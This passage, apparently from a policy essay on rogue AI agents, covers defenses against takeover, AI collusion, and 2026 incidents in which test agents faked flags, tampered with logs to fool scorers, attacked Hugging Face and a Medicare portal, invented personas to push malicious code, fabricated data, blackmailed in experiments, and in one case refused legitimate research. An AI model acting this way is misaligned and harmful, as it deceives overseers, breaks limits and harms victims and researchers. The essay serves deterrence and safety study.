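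Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous. He compared the AI to OpenAI, which could adopt many reforms to prevent a concentration of power. It has not done so, yet the public has not concluded that it is malicious. An AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Finnveden answered that employees have more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. He expected the pressure to have a substantial effect if the whole company wanted the defenses and was suspicious of the AI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but said he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

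Thane Ruthenis thinks people couldn't rely on checking the AI's work, at least for tools meant to hold a superintelligence to a bargain. Even a tool that came with a mathematical proof might exploit a bug in the program that checks proofs, or a predictable error in human judgment. This worry is more serious for complicated software than for a lamp, whose brightness anyone can measure with an old instrument. It doesn't apply to equipment that people design and install before such AIs exist, though the AIs might later maintain or control it.

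### Many rivals or one coalition

Buterin's defenses therefore need AIs that are not all on the same side. Demski argued that these defenses require a world with many more independent powers than AI 2027 predicts, and that more companies might not be enough. Even hundreds or thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the supposedly rival AIs could share the same faults, which would be a common-cause failure.

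Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or crush them. He fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose, and he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would still have to build a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra safety work to delay it by more than three months. Davidson considers a six-month gap tolerable because building the physical means for a takeover would take years. He sees Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge every project into one, because if they stay separate, a single company that got its AI right could protect people from the others' AIs.

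Several untrustworthy AIs might also conspire. Finnveden thinks they could probably coordinate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could betray the others to humans in return for a reward. If each of five AIs had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one betrayal would be 41%. But AIs with similar training might all make the same choice, in which case the chance would stay near 10%. Finnveden supports offering such rewards, but doubts that people would credibly promise enough, or could always tell which of the AIs accusing each other was telling the truth.

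### Hardening without limits on dangerous models

A different argument concerns the spread of dangerous AI to many people, rather than an attack by the strongest AI in the world. It comes from a reader's comment on *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile of the risk that AI will let a few people take control. The reader argued that society would need a strong defense against every catastrophic weapon that a widely available AI could cheaply design, and that such defenses are unlikely to exist for all of them. If society has an independent 95% chance of being able to stop each weapon, its chance of being able to stop all of them is 60% for 10 weapons and 8% for 50.

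Installing defenses everywhere takes years, and nobody can recall an openly released model in the meantime. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that threats can't make up for the missing defenses either, because mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. The essay concludes that some central authority has to control dangerous systems before anyone distributes them.

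The reader still saw some value in hardening, since each new defense raises the level at which AI becomes too dangerous to release. If society could stop mirror life but not insect-sized drones, it could release AIs that can design mirror life but not the drones. Society would still need a limit on models, and hardening would determine where that limit should be.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually taken to be an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Byrnes expects that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attackers have the advantage and people would not trust the good AGIs enough. He suggests only extreme measures may work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly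 AGIs that humans can no longer correct.

These proposals all require enormous power in a few hands. Limiting who gets dangerous models also doesn't prevent one from going rogue inside a company allowed to have it, which is how the disaster in AI 2027 begins. Buterin worries that backing one dominant AI would leave nobody able to resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo agrees that this is dangerous and favors international regulation of AGI development instead. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, doubted that a binding treaty was feasible while any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto it.

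### The reply that one barrier is brittle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject limits on models as the main defense. They argue that such limits depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat the limits, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defenses.

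Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and these efforts partly worked because bomb-makers need enriched uranium. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and the methods for building it are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading for longer than that, governments would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers publish.

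Narayanan and Kapoor cite programs that automatically search software for flaws as evidence for resilience. These programs have long outperformed unaided humans and are free for anyone to use, yet they became mainly defensive tools because developers could run them with better access to their own code. The example fits human attackers using tools that defenders also have. It provides little evidence about an attacker whose AI is far better than anything the defenders can use, or about an AI that chooses its own targets. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the many steps between information and a working weapon. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders whether or not AI helped the customer.

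They concede that limiting access to advanced AI may help in the short run, and that the transition will not be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. Resilience also needs many institutions to cooperate, and they admit the US government is not good at arranging this. So although resilience has no single chokepoint, it has many parts that someone may neglect, and an attacker that can choose its route will look for those.

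### What partial defenses can buy

A defense that a superintelligence could defeat may still hold until an AI that capable exists. If attackers' ability doubled every four months, a defense that took eight times today's ability to defeat would hold for a year. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, thinks their defenses would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent new strategies. He calls them a stopgap that would gain months to years, which might be crucial if people use the time to make AI trustworthy or to agree on limits.

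Partial defenses could also expose a dangerous AI early. Barten and Martin use the word "blitz" for an early attack by an AI that expects to be deleted and gambles on striking first. They add that an AI might also attack too soon because it misjudges its strength. If defenses stop such an attack, people learn that the danger is real while they can still respond. A patient AI would not give this warning, because good defenses would lead it to wait until it was stronger. People might also ignore a warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in the same LessWrong discussion that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous.

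Both sides expect defenses to be useful against weaker rogue agents that appear earlier. Kokotajlo concedes that it may be tolerable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, as long as the most powerful ones are not. The reader who wanted limits on models still thought investing in defense was broadly a good idea. On the other side, Buterin accepts that a war with an AI using biological weapons would be extremely dangerous even with all his measures in place, and that defense becomes unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of the rest.

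## Do AI agents change course when they face a penalty?

Researchers can partly test whether threats restrain AI agents by watching what agents do when breaking a rule is likely to bring a penalty. An agent may hold back because it expects a sanction and counts it as a loss, and punishment deters only this kind of agent. Another may treat the rule as binding even if nobody would find out, in which case it mainly needs clear instructions. A third may be pursuing a reward that breaking the rule would not bring, such as a passing score on a test, and it needs a scoring system that doesn't reward cheating.

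Much of the evidence comes from 2026, when agents attacked real computer systems during training or testing. It consists largely of reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out what to do. A trace can be an inaccurate account of what drives the model, so Lemieux and Abouzeid use words such as "believed" only to report what a trace contains. The same caution applies to the accounts below.

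### A check that did not exist

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. An agent proves it has solved a task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

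Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted such a flag. OpenAI did not check transcripts for this, but the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way.

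The agents' caution is the clearest sign in these incidents that an expected penalty can change what an agent does. They avoided the easiest way to cheat because they imagined a scorer who would penalize it. But they did not stop cheating, and instead looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the imaginary penalty contributed to the agents' move from cheating on a test to attacking another company.

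Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. By the model's count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or strengthening the group. The researchers did not have time to check the sorting in detail.

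The agents also thought about detection, mostly by machines. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. They usually tried to evade whatever blocked their next step. This is more consistent with agents treating checks as obstacles than with agents worrying about what people might do to them later. The researchers could not rule out subtler concealment that their search missed.

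These agents differed from typical AI products. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and only a small number of its staff used the model, for internal research. A model trained differently might have given up when it found its task was impossible.

### Agents that accepted their own termination

Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or ruin their task, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Many volunteers already considered themselves "poisoned", meaning that they had seen a flag obtained the wrong way and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Other agents recruited these volunteers by telling them they had no score left to lose.

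One poisoned agent still had a very large budget for further work. At first it worried that stopping early would end its chance of success. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine the experiment's outcome. In another case, an agent approved an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to proceed.

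Threatening to shut these agents down would have achieved little, because they thought they had already lost what they were working for. Agents that still expected to pass behaved more cautiously. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer but removed it minutes before submitting its work, after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own task in more than 20%. Another, already poisoned, hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then agreed that the information was worth more to the group.

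The agents therefore did weigh losses, but they mostly tried to protect a score. A penalty that reduced the score might have influenced them more than the prospect of termination, but only if it left them something to lose. Once an agent expects to be disqualified for a small violation, the threat of disqualification gives it no reason to avoid a larger one. Economists call this a failure of marginal deterrence, and it affects human offenders too. If robbery and murder carry the same sentence, a robber has less reason to leave a witness alive.

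War on the Rocks describes a "kamikaze logic" in these experiments but warns against attributing loyalty or a fear of death to the agents. An agent that gives up its run or hesitates may only be following a calculation about scores, so neither behavior shows that it valued its own survival.

### Refusals without a threat

Some agents refused to join although nobody had threatened them. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed away from it. Another called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't," according to OpenAI's account, which Lemieux and Abouzeid quote. Respect for a rule explains these refusals better than fear of a penalty, because the agents said they refused because the act was wrong.

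Rules sometimes limited what agents did even while their group was breaking into computers. One agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, but it asked the group for permission first. Another agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person outside the test, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both appear to have accepted a limit on deceiving people.

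Most agents recognized the rule and broke it anyway. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes another that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and risky but put the goal first. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

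Refusal can also spread from one agent to others. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude agents to invent new kinds of AI misbehavior for research. One agent expressed discomfort in its reasoning trace and declined. Later agents that shared a notebook with it also declined, and people noticed only after three days. No penalty prompted the change. A tendency to refuse can therefore interfere with legitimate research as well as prevent attacks.

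### What happened when agents met a warning

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 cybersecurity tests between July 25 and 28, 2026. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the tests, or about 8%, agents took 19 actions that the test did not allow. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them over 43 tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two over 35, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

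In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent knew it was under suspicion, but it kept its goal and changed its method. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

Some of these agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe they had no permitted way to finish. Others behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the institute concluded that the faults did not fully explain the behavior. It also noted that nobody had specifically told the agent with the invented identities not to use the open internet or manipulate people.

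Signs that an attack was unauthorized had more effect in Anthropic's tests. The company found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic says it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized a real company and took being able to reach its system as permission to attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the model attacked significantly less often when Anthropic repeated the test with signs that the attack was unauthorized. An internal research model stopped without such signs once it recognized that its target was a real company.

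These results suggest that some models respond to a rule when they understand that it applies, but they don't rule out that fear of a penalty also plays a part. A sign that an attack is unauthorized may also make the model think that someone is watching, or make it less likely to believe that it is in a simulation. To separate these effects, researchers would have to tell the model both that it lacks permission and that nobody will find out.

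The models also differed greatly. When Anthropic recreated the incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. This gap matters for a general answer because a threat that restrains one model may have no effect on another.

Incidents of this kind were rare among all tests. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have gained internet access, later widened the search to 481 million, and found only the four cases. Four in 141,000 is about one in 35,000, but that rate includes runs with no real target within reach. The 80% figure is a better guide to what Mythos 5 does when it can reach one.

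### When breaking the rule earns the reward

Other incidents look more like the pursuit of reward. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model wrote themselves notes with instructions to conceal mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and admitting it only if asked. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI suspected deceptive answers had earned higher rewards in training. If so, the model learned to deceive because deception was rewarded, and a rule against it would have had to counteract that training.

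Another OpenAI model had to find earnings figures for a county. When it could not get the data by ordinary means, it signed in to a service with a leaked key, failed again, and made up nine values that it claimed to have copied from a chart. The obvious alternative for a human employee would have been to report that the figures were unavailable. OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping safely in such situations. This encourages honesty without threats and can work even if the model doesn't care about its own future, but only while the developer controls the model's training.

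### Eighteen incidents and three kinds of deterrence

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared criminological theories with 18 incidents from 2026 and separately tested three forms of deterrence. They included incidents with an accessible first-hand account, such as a company's disclosure or a victim's report, and excluded those where a human had directed the misuse. They each classified every incident independently, then resolved their disagreements.

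| Form | What an agent would do | What Lemieux and Abouzeid found |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Anticipate a sanction and hold back | Nothing in the incidents corresponds to it |
| Perceptual | Behave differently depending on how likely detection seems | A partial fit, in an unclear direction |
| Restrictive | Keep offending, but in a way that is harder to punish | An analogy, based on experiments outside the 18 incidents |

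The evidence for perceptual deterrence includes a follow-up experiment in which Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The model seems to have taken account of who was watching, but observation made it less candid. In 11 of 20 runs of another test, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. In 12 of the 20, it mentioned in its traces that it might be in a test. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it fears discovery, because it has learned what testers want, or because it thinks nothing real depends on its choice.

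The idea of restrictive deterrence comes from research on human offenders. In a 1996 study, the criminologist Bruce Jacobs applied it to crack dealers who adapted to the risk of arrest by trying to identify undercover police, but didn't give up the trade. Similarly, penalizing an AI model's visible reasoning can hide misconduct without ending it. Lemieux and Abouzeid see this as a difficulty for Nerantzi and Sartor's plan to build sanctions into an agent's objective. If developers can impose a penalty only through training, they may teach the agent to evade it unless they keep what they penalize separate from what they monitor.

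The absence of classical deterrence in these incidents is weaker evidence that agents cannot be deterred than it first appears. By Lemieux and Abouzeid's own account, the consequences of the attacks fell on developers, test partners and victims, not on the agents. Because the agents faced no credible sanction, the incidents do not show how they would respond to one, and advocates of deterrence would also have predicted the attacks.

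Another problem is that the study covers only disclosed violations, so it has no cases in which an agent had the opportunity to attack and held back. If a threat stopped 99 agents out of 100, only the remaining one would appear among the incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge the missing cases. They add that only the UK tests came with a count of all runs, and that incidents from the same company are not independent.

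The study also identifies who acted with more confidence than it explains why. It rates its explanation as high-confidence only for academic experiments on price collusion, and as medium-confidence for the Hugging Face attack, because accounts of the attack's purpose differ. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent was looking for solutions to its tasks, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the goal of learning about the scorer. Either purpose could count as ordinary reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend. But agents that expected disqualification were anticipating a kind of penalty, so classical deterrence arguably played a larger part in the attack than Lemieux and Abouzeid allow.

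### Experiments with replacement, detection and fines

Controlled experiments can show what happened in the runs where an agent behaved well. Lynch and colleagues ran the replacement experiment mentioned earlier, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which models managed email for an invented company. In one version, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions against such behavior lowered the rate, but not to zero.

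The blackmail result is weak evidence about deterrence, because the replacement did not depend on the model's behavior. A model that stayed honest would still lose its position, while blackmail offered a chance of keeping it. In a test of deterrence, the executive would have promised that the model could stay if it behaved well. The researchers also designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the percentages don't predict how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

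Claude Opus 4 also resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the scenario was real (about 55% of runs) than when it stated that it was being tested (about 6.5%). These beliefs may not have caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign them at random. Whatever led the model to suspect a test in a particular run may also have made it less inclined to blackmail anyone.

An earlier experiment did vary the stated risk of being caught. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer et al., 2023) had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. The model was under pressure to make money and received an inside tip, but had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It made the trade less often when the prompt described a higher chance of discovery.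 Deterrence predicts this pattern, but GPT-4 is now an old model, and the experiment relied on a written description of the risk. A model may have learned from human stories that people avoid crimes when they expect to be caught, and may continue the prompt as if it were one of those stories.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tested sanctions more directly, using language models to run competing firms in a simulated market. It compared a market without rules, one where the models' instructions banned collusion, and one where a monitoring system also imposed sanctions announced in advance. Over 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with sanctions. The written ban alone made no reliable difference.

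This supports the argument that a penalty can restrain an agent that feels no fear, provided the penalty reduces something the agent is pursuing. In the market that was profit, as in Nerantzi and Sartor's example of a trading agent. But the experiment combined monitoring and sanctions, so it can't show how much each contributed. A sanction can also make collusion harder to continue, which would restrain the firms even if they never anticipated the sanction. And the models could not leave the market, disable the monitor or hide their profits, as a rogue agent might try to.

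The written ban failed, but Claude Opus 4.7 attacked less often after signs that it lacked permission. The two experiments used different models, tasks and wording for the rule. Colluding firms also gain in every round, and a slightly higher price may be easier to excuse than a break-in. These results don't show whether rules or penalties generally work better on AI agents.

### Varying the sanction, the risk and the rule separately

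A better experiment would give an agent a task with two routes: a permitted one that is slow and often fails, and a second one that nearly always works. Researchers would independently vary whether the agent has permission to use the second route, whether anyone is likely to detect a violation, and whether a violation brings a sanction. Two settings for each would give eight combinations. The table lists how an agent would be expected to behave if it had only one of the motives.

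| Change | Agent that weighs sanctions | Agent that respects the rule | Agent that pursues only its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a sanction when detection is likely | Uses the second route less | No change | Uses it less only if the sanction lowers the score |
| Add a sanction when detection is impossible | No change | No change | No change |
| Make detection likelier with no sanction | No change | No change | No change, unless detection cancels the score |
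| Withdraw permission, with no sanction or detection | No change | Uses it less | No change |

The distinctive sign of deterrence is that the sanction and the chance of detection change an agent's behavior only in combination, which is why the attacker's calculation multiplies them (qS). Suppose that agents without permission take the forbidden route 30% of the time, and that a sanction lowers this to 20% only when detection is likely. Researchers would need about 2,500 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that pattern from random variation. They would also have to repeat the experiment for each model, because models differed so much in Anthropic's tests.

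The kind of penalty also matters, because losing points, ending the run, deleting every copy of the agent and draining an account it needs would each threaten something different. An agent that responds only to lost points is still pursuing its score, and that penalty would not deter a rogue agent that has stopped caring about its developer's tests. If the threat of deletion restrained an agent even when its score was safe, that would be better evidence that it values staying in operation.

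The agents would also have to believe the threat. Researchers could impose the penalties and let an agent keep its memory over many rounds, so that it learns from experience as well as from the prompt. They could also check whether the results hold in runs where the agent shows no sign of suspecting a test. Even so, a model under its developer's control has more reason to expect punishment than one that has copied itself to computers around the world.

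Finally, researchers would have to count every violation, including those the agent believes nobody can see. If the agent responded to a sanction by learning to conceal two out of three violations, the detected rate could fall from 30% to 10% while the true rate stayed at 30%. Someone who saw only the detected violations would conclude that the sanction had reduced violations.

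## Can an attack be traced, and can identity checks stop an agent?

A penalty can restrain an agent or the people behind it only if someone can find them. In the attacker's calculation, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker. Investigators usually look first for the machine that sent the attack, then for the model that directed it, then for the principal behind the model, and finally for evidence strong enough to convince a court or justify retaliation by a government.

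If a failure at any stage ends the search, the chance of punishment is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose investigators find the machine in 90% of attacks, the model in 70% of those cases, the principal in 60% of those, and enough proof in half of those. Punishment then follows only about 19% of attacks. In the first row of the earlier table, where q was 0.4, any sanction above 112.5 was enough to deter. With q at about 0.19, the sanction would have to exceed about 238. Blocking the attacking machine requires only the first stage, so a defender could still do that in 90% of attacks.

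*How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties an AI's act to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which tells one AI agent from another. Thin identification is enough to sue the principal, but penalizing an agent also requires thick identification. Both kinds are difficult because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and a single conversation with a language model can move between chips around the world.

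### How two companies found the same attacker

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download. The attack came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, any of which might have been gone by the time an investigator traced it, and the agents' control messages moved between public services.

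The agents also used other people's accounts, which made the attack even harder to trace because following an action back to one of these accounts would have led to a bystander. According to OpenAI, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for other agents to use. The agents stored tools and stolen credentials in a stranger's account at another company. They also launched part of the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login.

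Inside OpenAI, many test runs shared one login to Artifactory, the software store where the agents left messages, so the login alone could not show which agent had acted. More than one model was also involved. The internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, and one of them used a stolen credential it had found on the shared message board.

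The two companies connected the incidents on July 20. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on their own systems, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files from the stranger's storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account.

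Each company held part of the evidence, and they matched it because OpenAI chose to get in touch. A criminal group would have had no reason to do that. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop the test. On June 27 an alert led its responders to agents that were scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board. The responders knew which test the agents came from, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, so knowing the source protected nobody.

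### Twelve weeks from Medicare to Canberra

The Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare statistics portal from OpenAI, not by tracing it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to June 18. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, puts it at 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still June 18 in Europe and America.

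| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the breach, after a review covering billions of runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the flaw is real |

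The warning took 84 days to reach the government, and OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 29 of those days. OpenAI emailed the warning to an address for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for another nine days, according to Information Age. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

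OpenAI could find the breach because it kept records of its agents' runs and searched them. If someone had run the same agent on private computers and deleted the records, the breach might never have been discovered.

### An operator nobody could name

In early 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent's operator came forward only in mid-February, and anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything it did.

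In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh tried to work out from style and timing who had written the article. He notes that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break. The operator's later statement contained spelling mistakes, and it used curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones, which suggested that a person had written it in a word processor. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one. These are one victim's estimates, and the operator's whole account could be invented. His estimates also leave a 25% chance that a human was directly responsible, which is too much doubt for a court to rule either way on who intended the attack.

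Hobbyists are not the only people who use several models. A report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities that combined models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company could see only the requests sent to its own model. If an attacker runs an open model on private hardware, no AI company has any record of the requests.

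One person can also run many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts, or nearly 90 each on average. A faulty database exposed 1.5 million digital keys that let agents use outside services. Anyone who copied a key might have acted under that agent's name, so even a correct record of which account acted would not prove who was behind it.

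Attacks are easier to trace when one company sees most of the campaign. Anthropic detected the China-linked espionage campaign mentioned earlier, which targeted about 30 organizations, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. But outsiders cannot easily check a conclusion based on a company's private records. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025) argues that companies can help trace an attack but only governments can impose sanctions for it, and it calls for governments to agree on standards of evidence. When AI agents carry out an attack, the developer often holds the best evidence and may also be the defendant. Agents that tamper with their own records, as some in the Hugging Face attack considered doing, would further weaken that evidence.

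### When the motive gives the attacker away

Some strategists think technical evidence of who attacked matters less than it seems. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that an attacker trying to change someone's behavior has to reveal what it wants, and the victim can then threaten that interest without knowing exactly who attacked. For example, if an unidentified NATO country attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members value, harming the culprit along with the rest. Like Uribe and colleagues, Blagden expects severe attacks to have fewer possible culprits, and he adds that they make the victim more determined to respond.

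He acknowledges that such retaliation could harm innocent states and civilians, and could escalate. It also requires the attack to have a visible political aim, but a thief or a spy may want only the victim's data.

The Hugging Face agents made no demands. Among other things, they took a private file belonging to CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests, which might have suggested that the attacker was an AI taking such a test. That would have narrowed the list of suspects but not identified the attacker. But the agents wanted a better result on a test, and only OpenAI could take that away. The Medicare agent wanted figures on health spending, which health economists also want, so its aim would have done little to identify it. When an agent exceeds its instructions, its immediate aim may also differ from anything its principal values, so a threat to that aim might not affect the principal.

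Blagden's argument could still help against a rogue agent that demanded something, such as more computing power. Even if defenders could not find the agent, they would know what to withhold. But they could not sensibly punish everyone who wants computing power, so knowing the demand would help them block the agent more than deter it.

### Identity as a trace and as a gate

Identity checks leave a record that investigators can trace, and they can also block access. Only blocking access can stop an agent that is not deterred by the threat of punishment. How well this works depends on who does the checking and what they check.

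| Check | Who checks what | How an agent might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks at cloud companies | The company checks a customer's identity and payment before renting out processors | Use a stolen account, recruit a real customer or find a less careful company |
| Screening of DNA orders | The manufacturer checks the buyer and compares the order with known dangerous sequences | Work through a buyer with genuine credentials, or find a manufacturer that does not screen |
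| Personhood credentials | A website checks that each account belongs to a different real person, without learning who it is | Buy, borrow or steal people's credentials |
| Agent identifiers | A service checks a digital credential that ties an agent to its operator | Pose as a human, or steal another agent's credential |

Identity checks are weaker against an agent that can keep trying. If a check catches 95% of false applications, an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting the number of attempts, or charging for each one, may therefore add more protection than a slightly better check. Identity checks also protect only the access routes that require them. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the Medicare agent got in through the portal's public reporting interface without a private account or password.

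Identity checks by cloud companies don't apply to an agent running on hijacked machines, and they may not cover every customer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Under such a rule, an agent could still get in through a domestic customer's stolen account.

AI companies can also check who uses their models. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown software flaws, to a group of organizations that maintain critical software. It added 150 more organizations in June 2026. They also describe a US export-control directive, in force in early July, that required Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models for all foreign nationals. This effectively disabled the models for every customer, presumably because Anthropic could not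 reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A customer check that recognized incident responders could have given them access to the commercial models while still blocking attackers.

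### Checking the order as well as the buyer

DNA manufacturers screen both the customer and the sequence. They check that the customer is a real laboratory with a plausible need, which leaves a record for investigators, but an agent can pass this check by persuading a legitimate scientist to place the order. The sequence check depends on what the DNA could do, so it works the same way regardless of who or what is buying. However, it can miss a dangerous sequence that does not resemble the ones on its list. Manufacturers still need the customer check because some laboratories have good reasons to order dangerous sequences.

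Screening offers little protection if a buyer can use a manufacturer that doesn't screen. A US framework published in 2024 aimed to make recipients of federal research money buy from manufacturers that screen, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised. This approach puts pressure on manufacturers through their customers, but it doesn't constrain an agent that spends stolen money and has no federal grant. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary.

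A test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent invented several people to win over a software maintainer, shows the same difference between checking a person and checking what the person submits. The agent, running on Mythos 5, created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the institute's technical paper as quoted by the developer Simon Willison, so the account check did not stop it. The paper leaves open how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people.

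Personhood credentials would have made that method harder. If the site had allowed each person only one account, the attacker would have needed five real people's credentials to invent five supporters. But a credential cannot prove that its owner is the one using it, and an agent could pay people to lend theirs. Sites would also have to turn away honest contributors who have no credential. In this case the maintainer stopped the attack by refusing the malicious code, without identifying anyone.

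### Identifiers for AI agents

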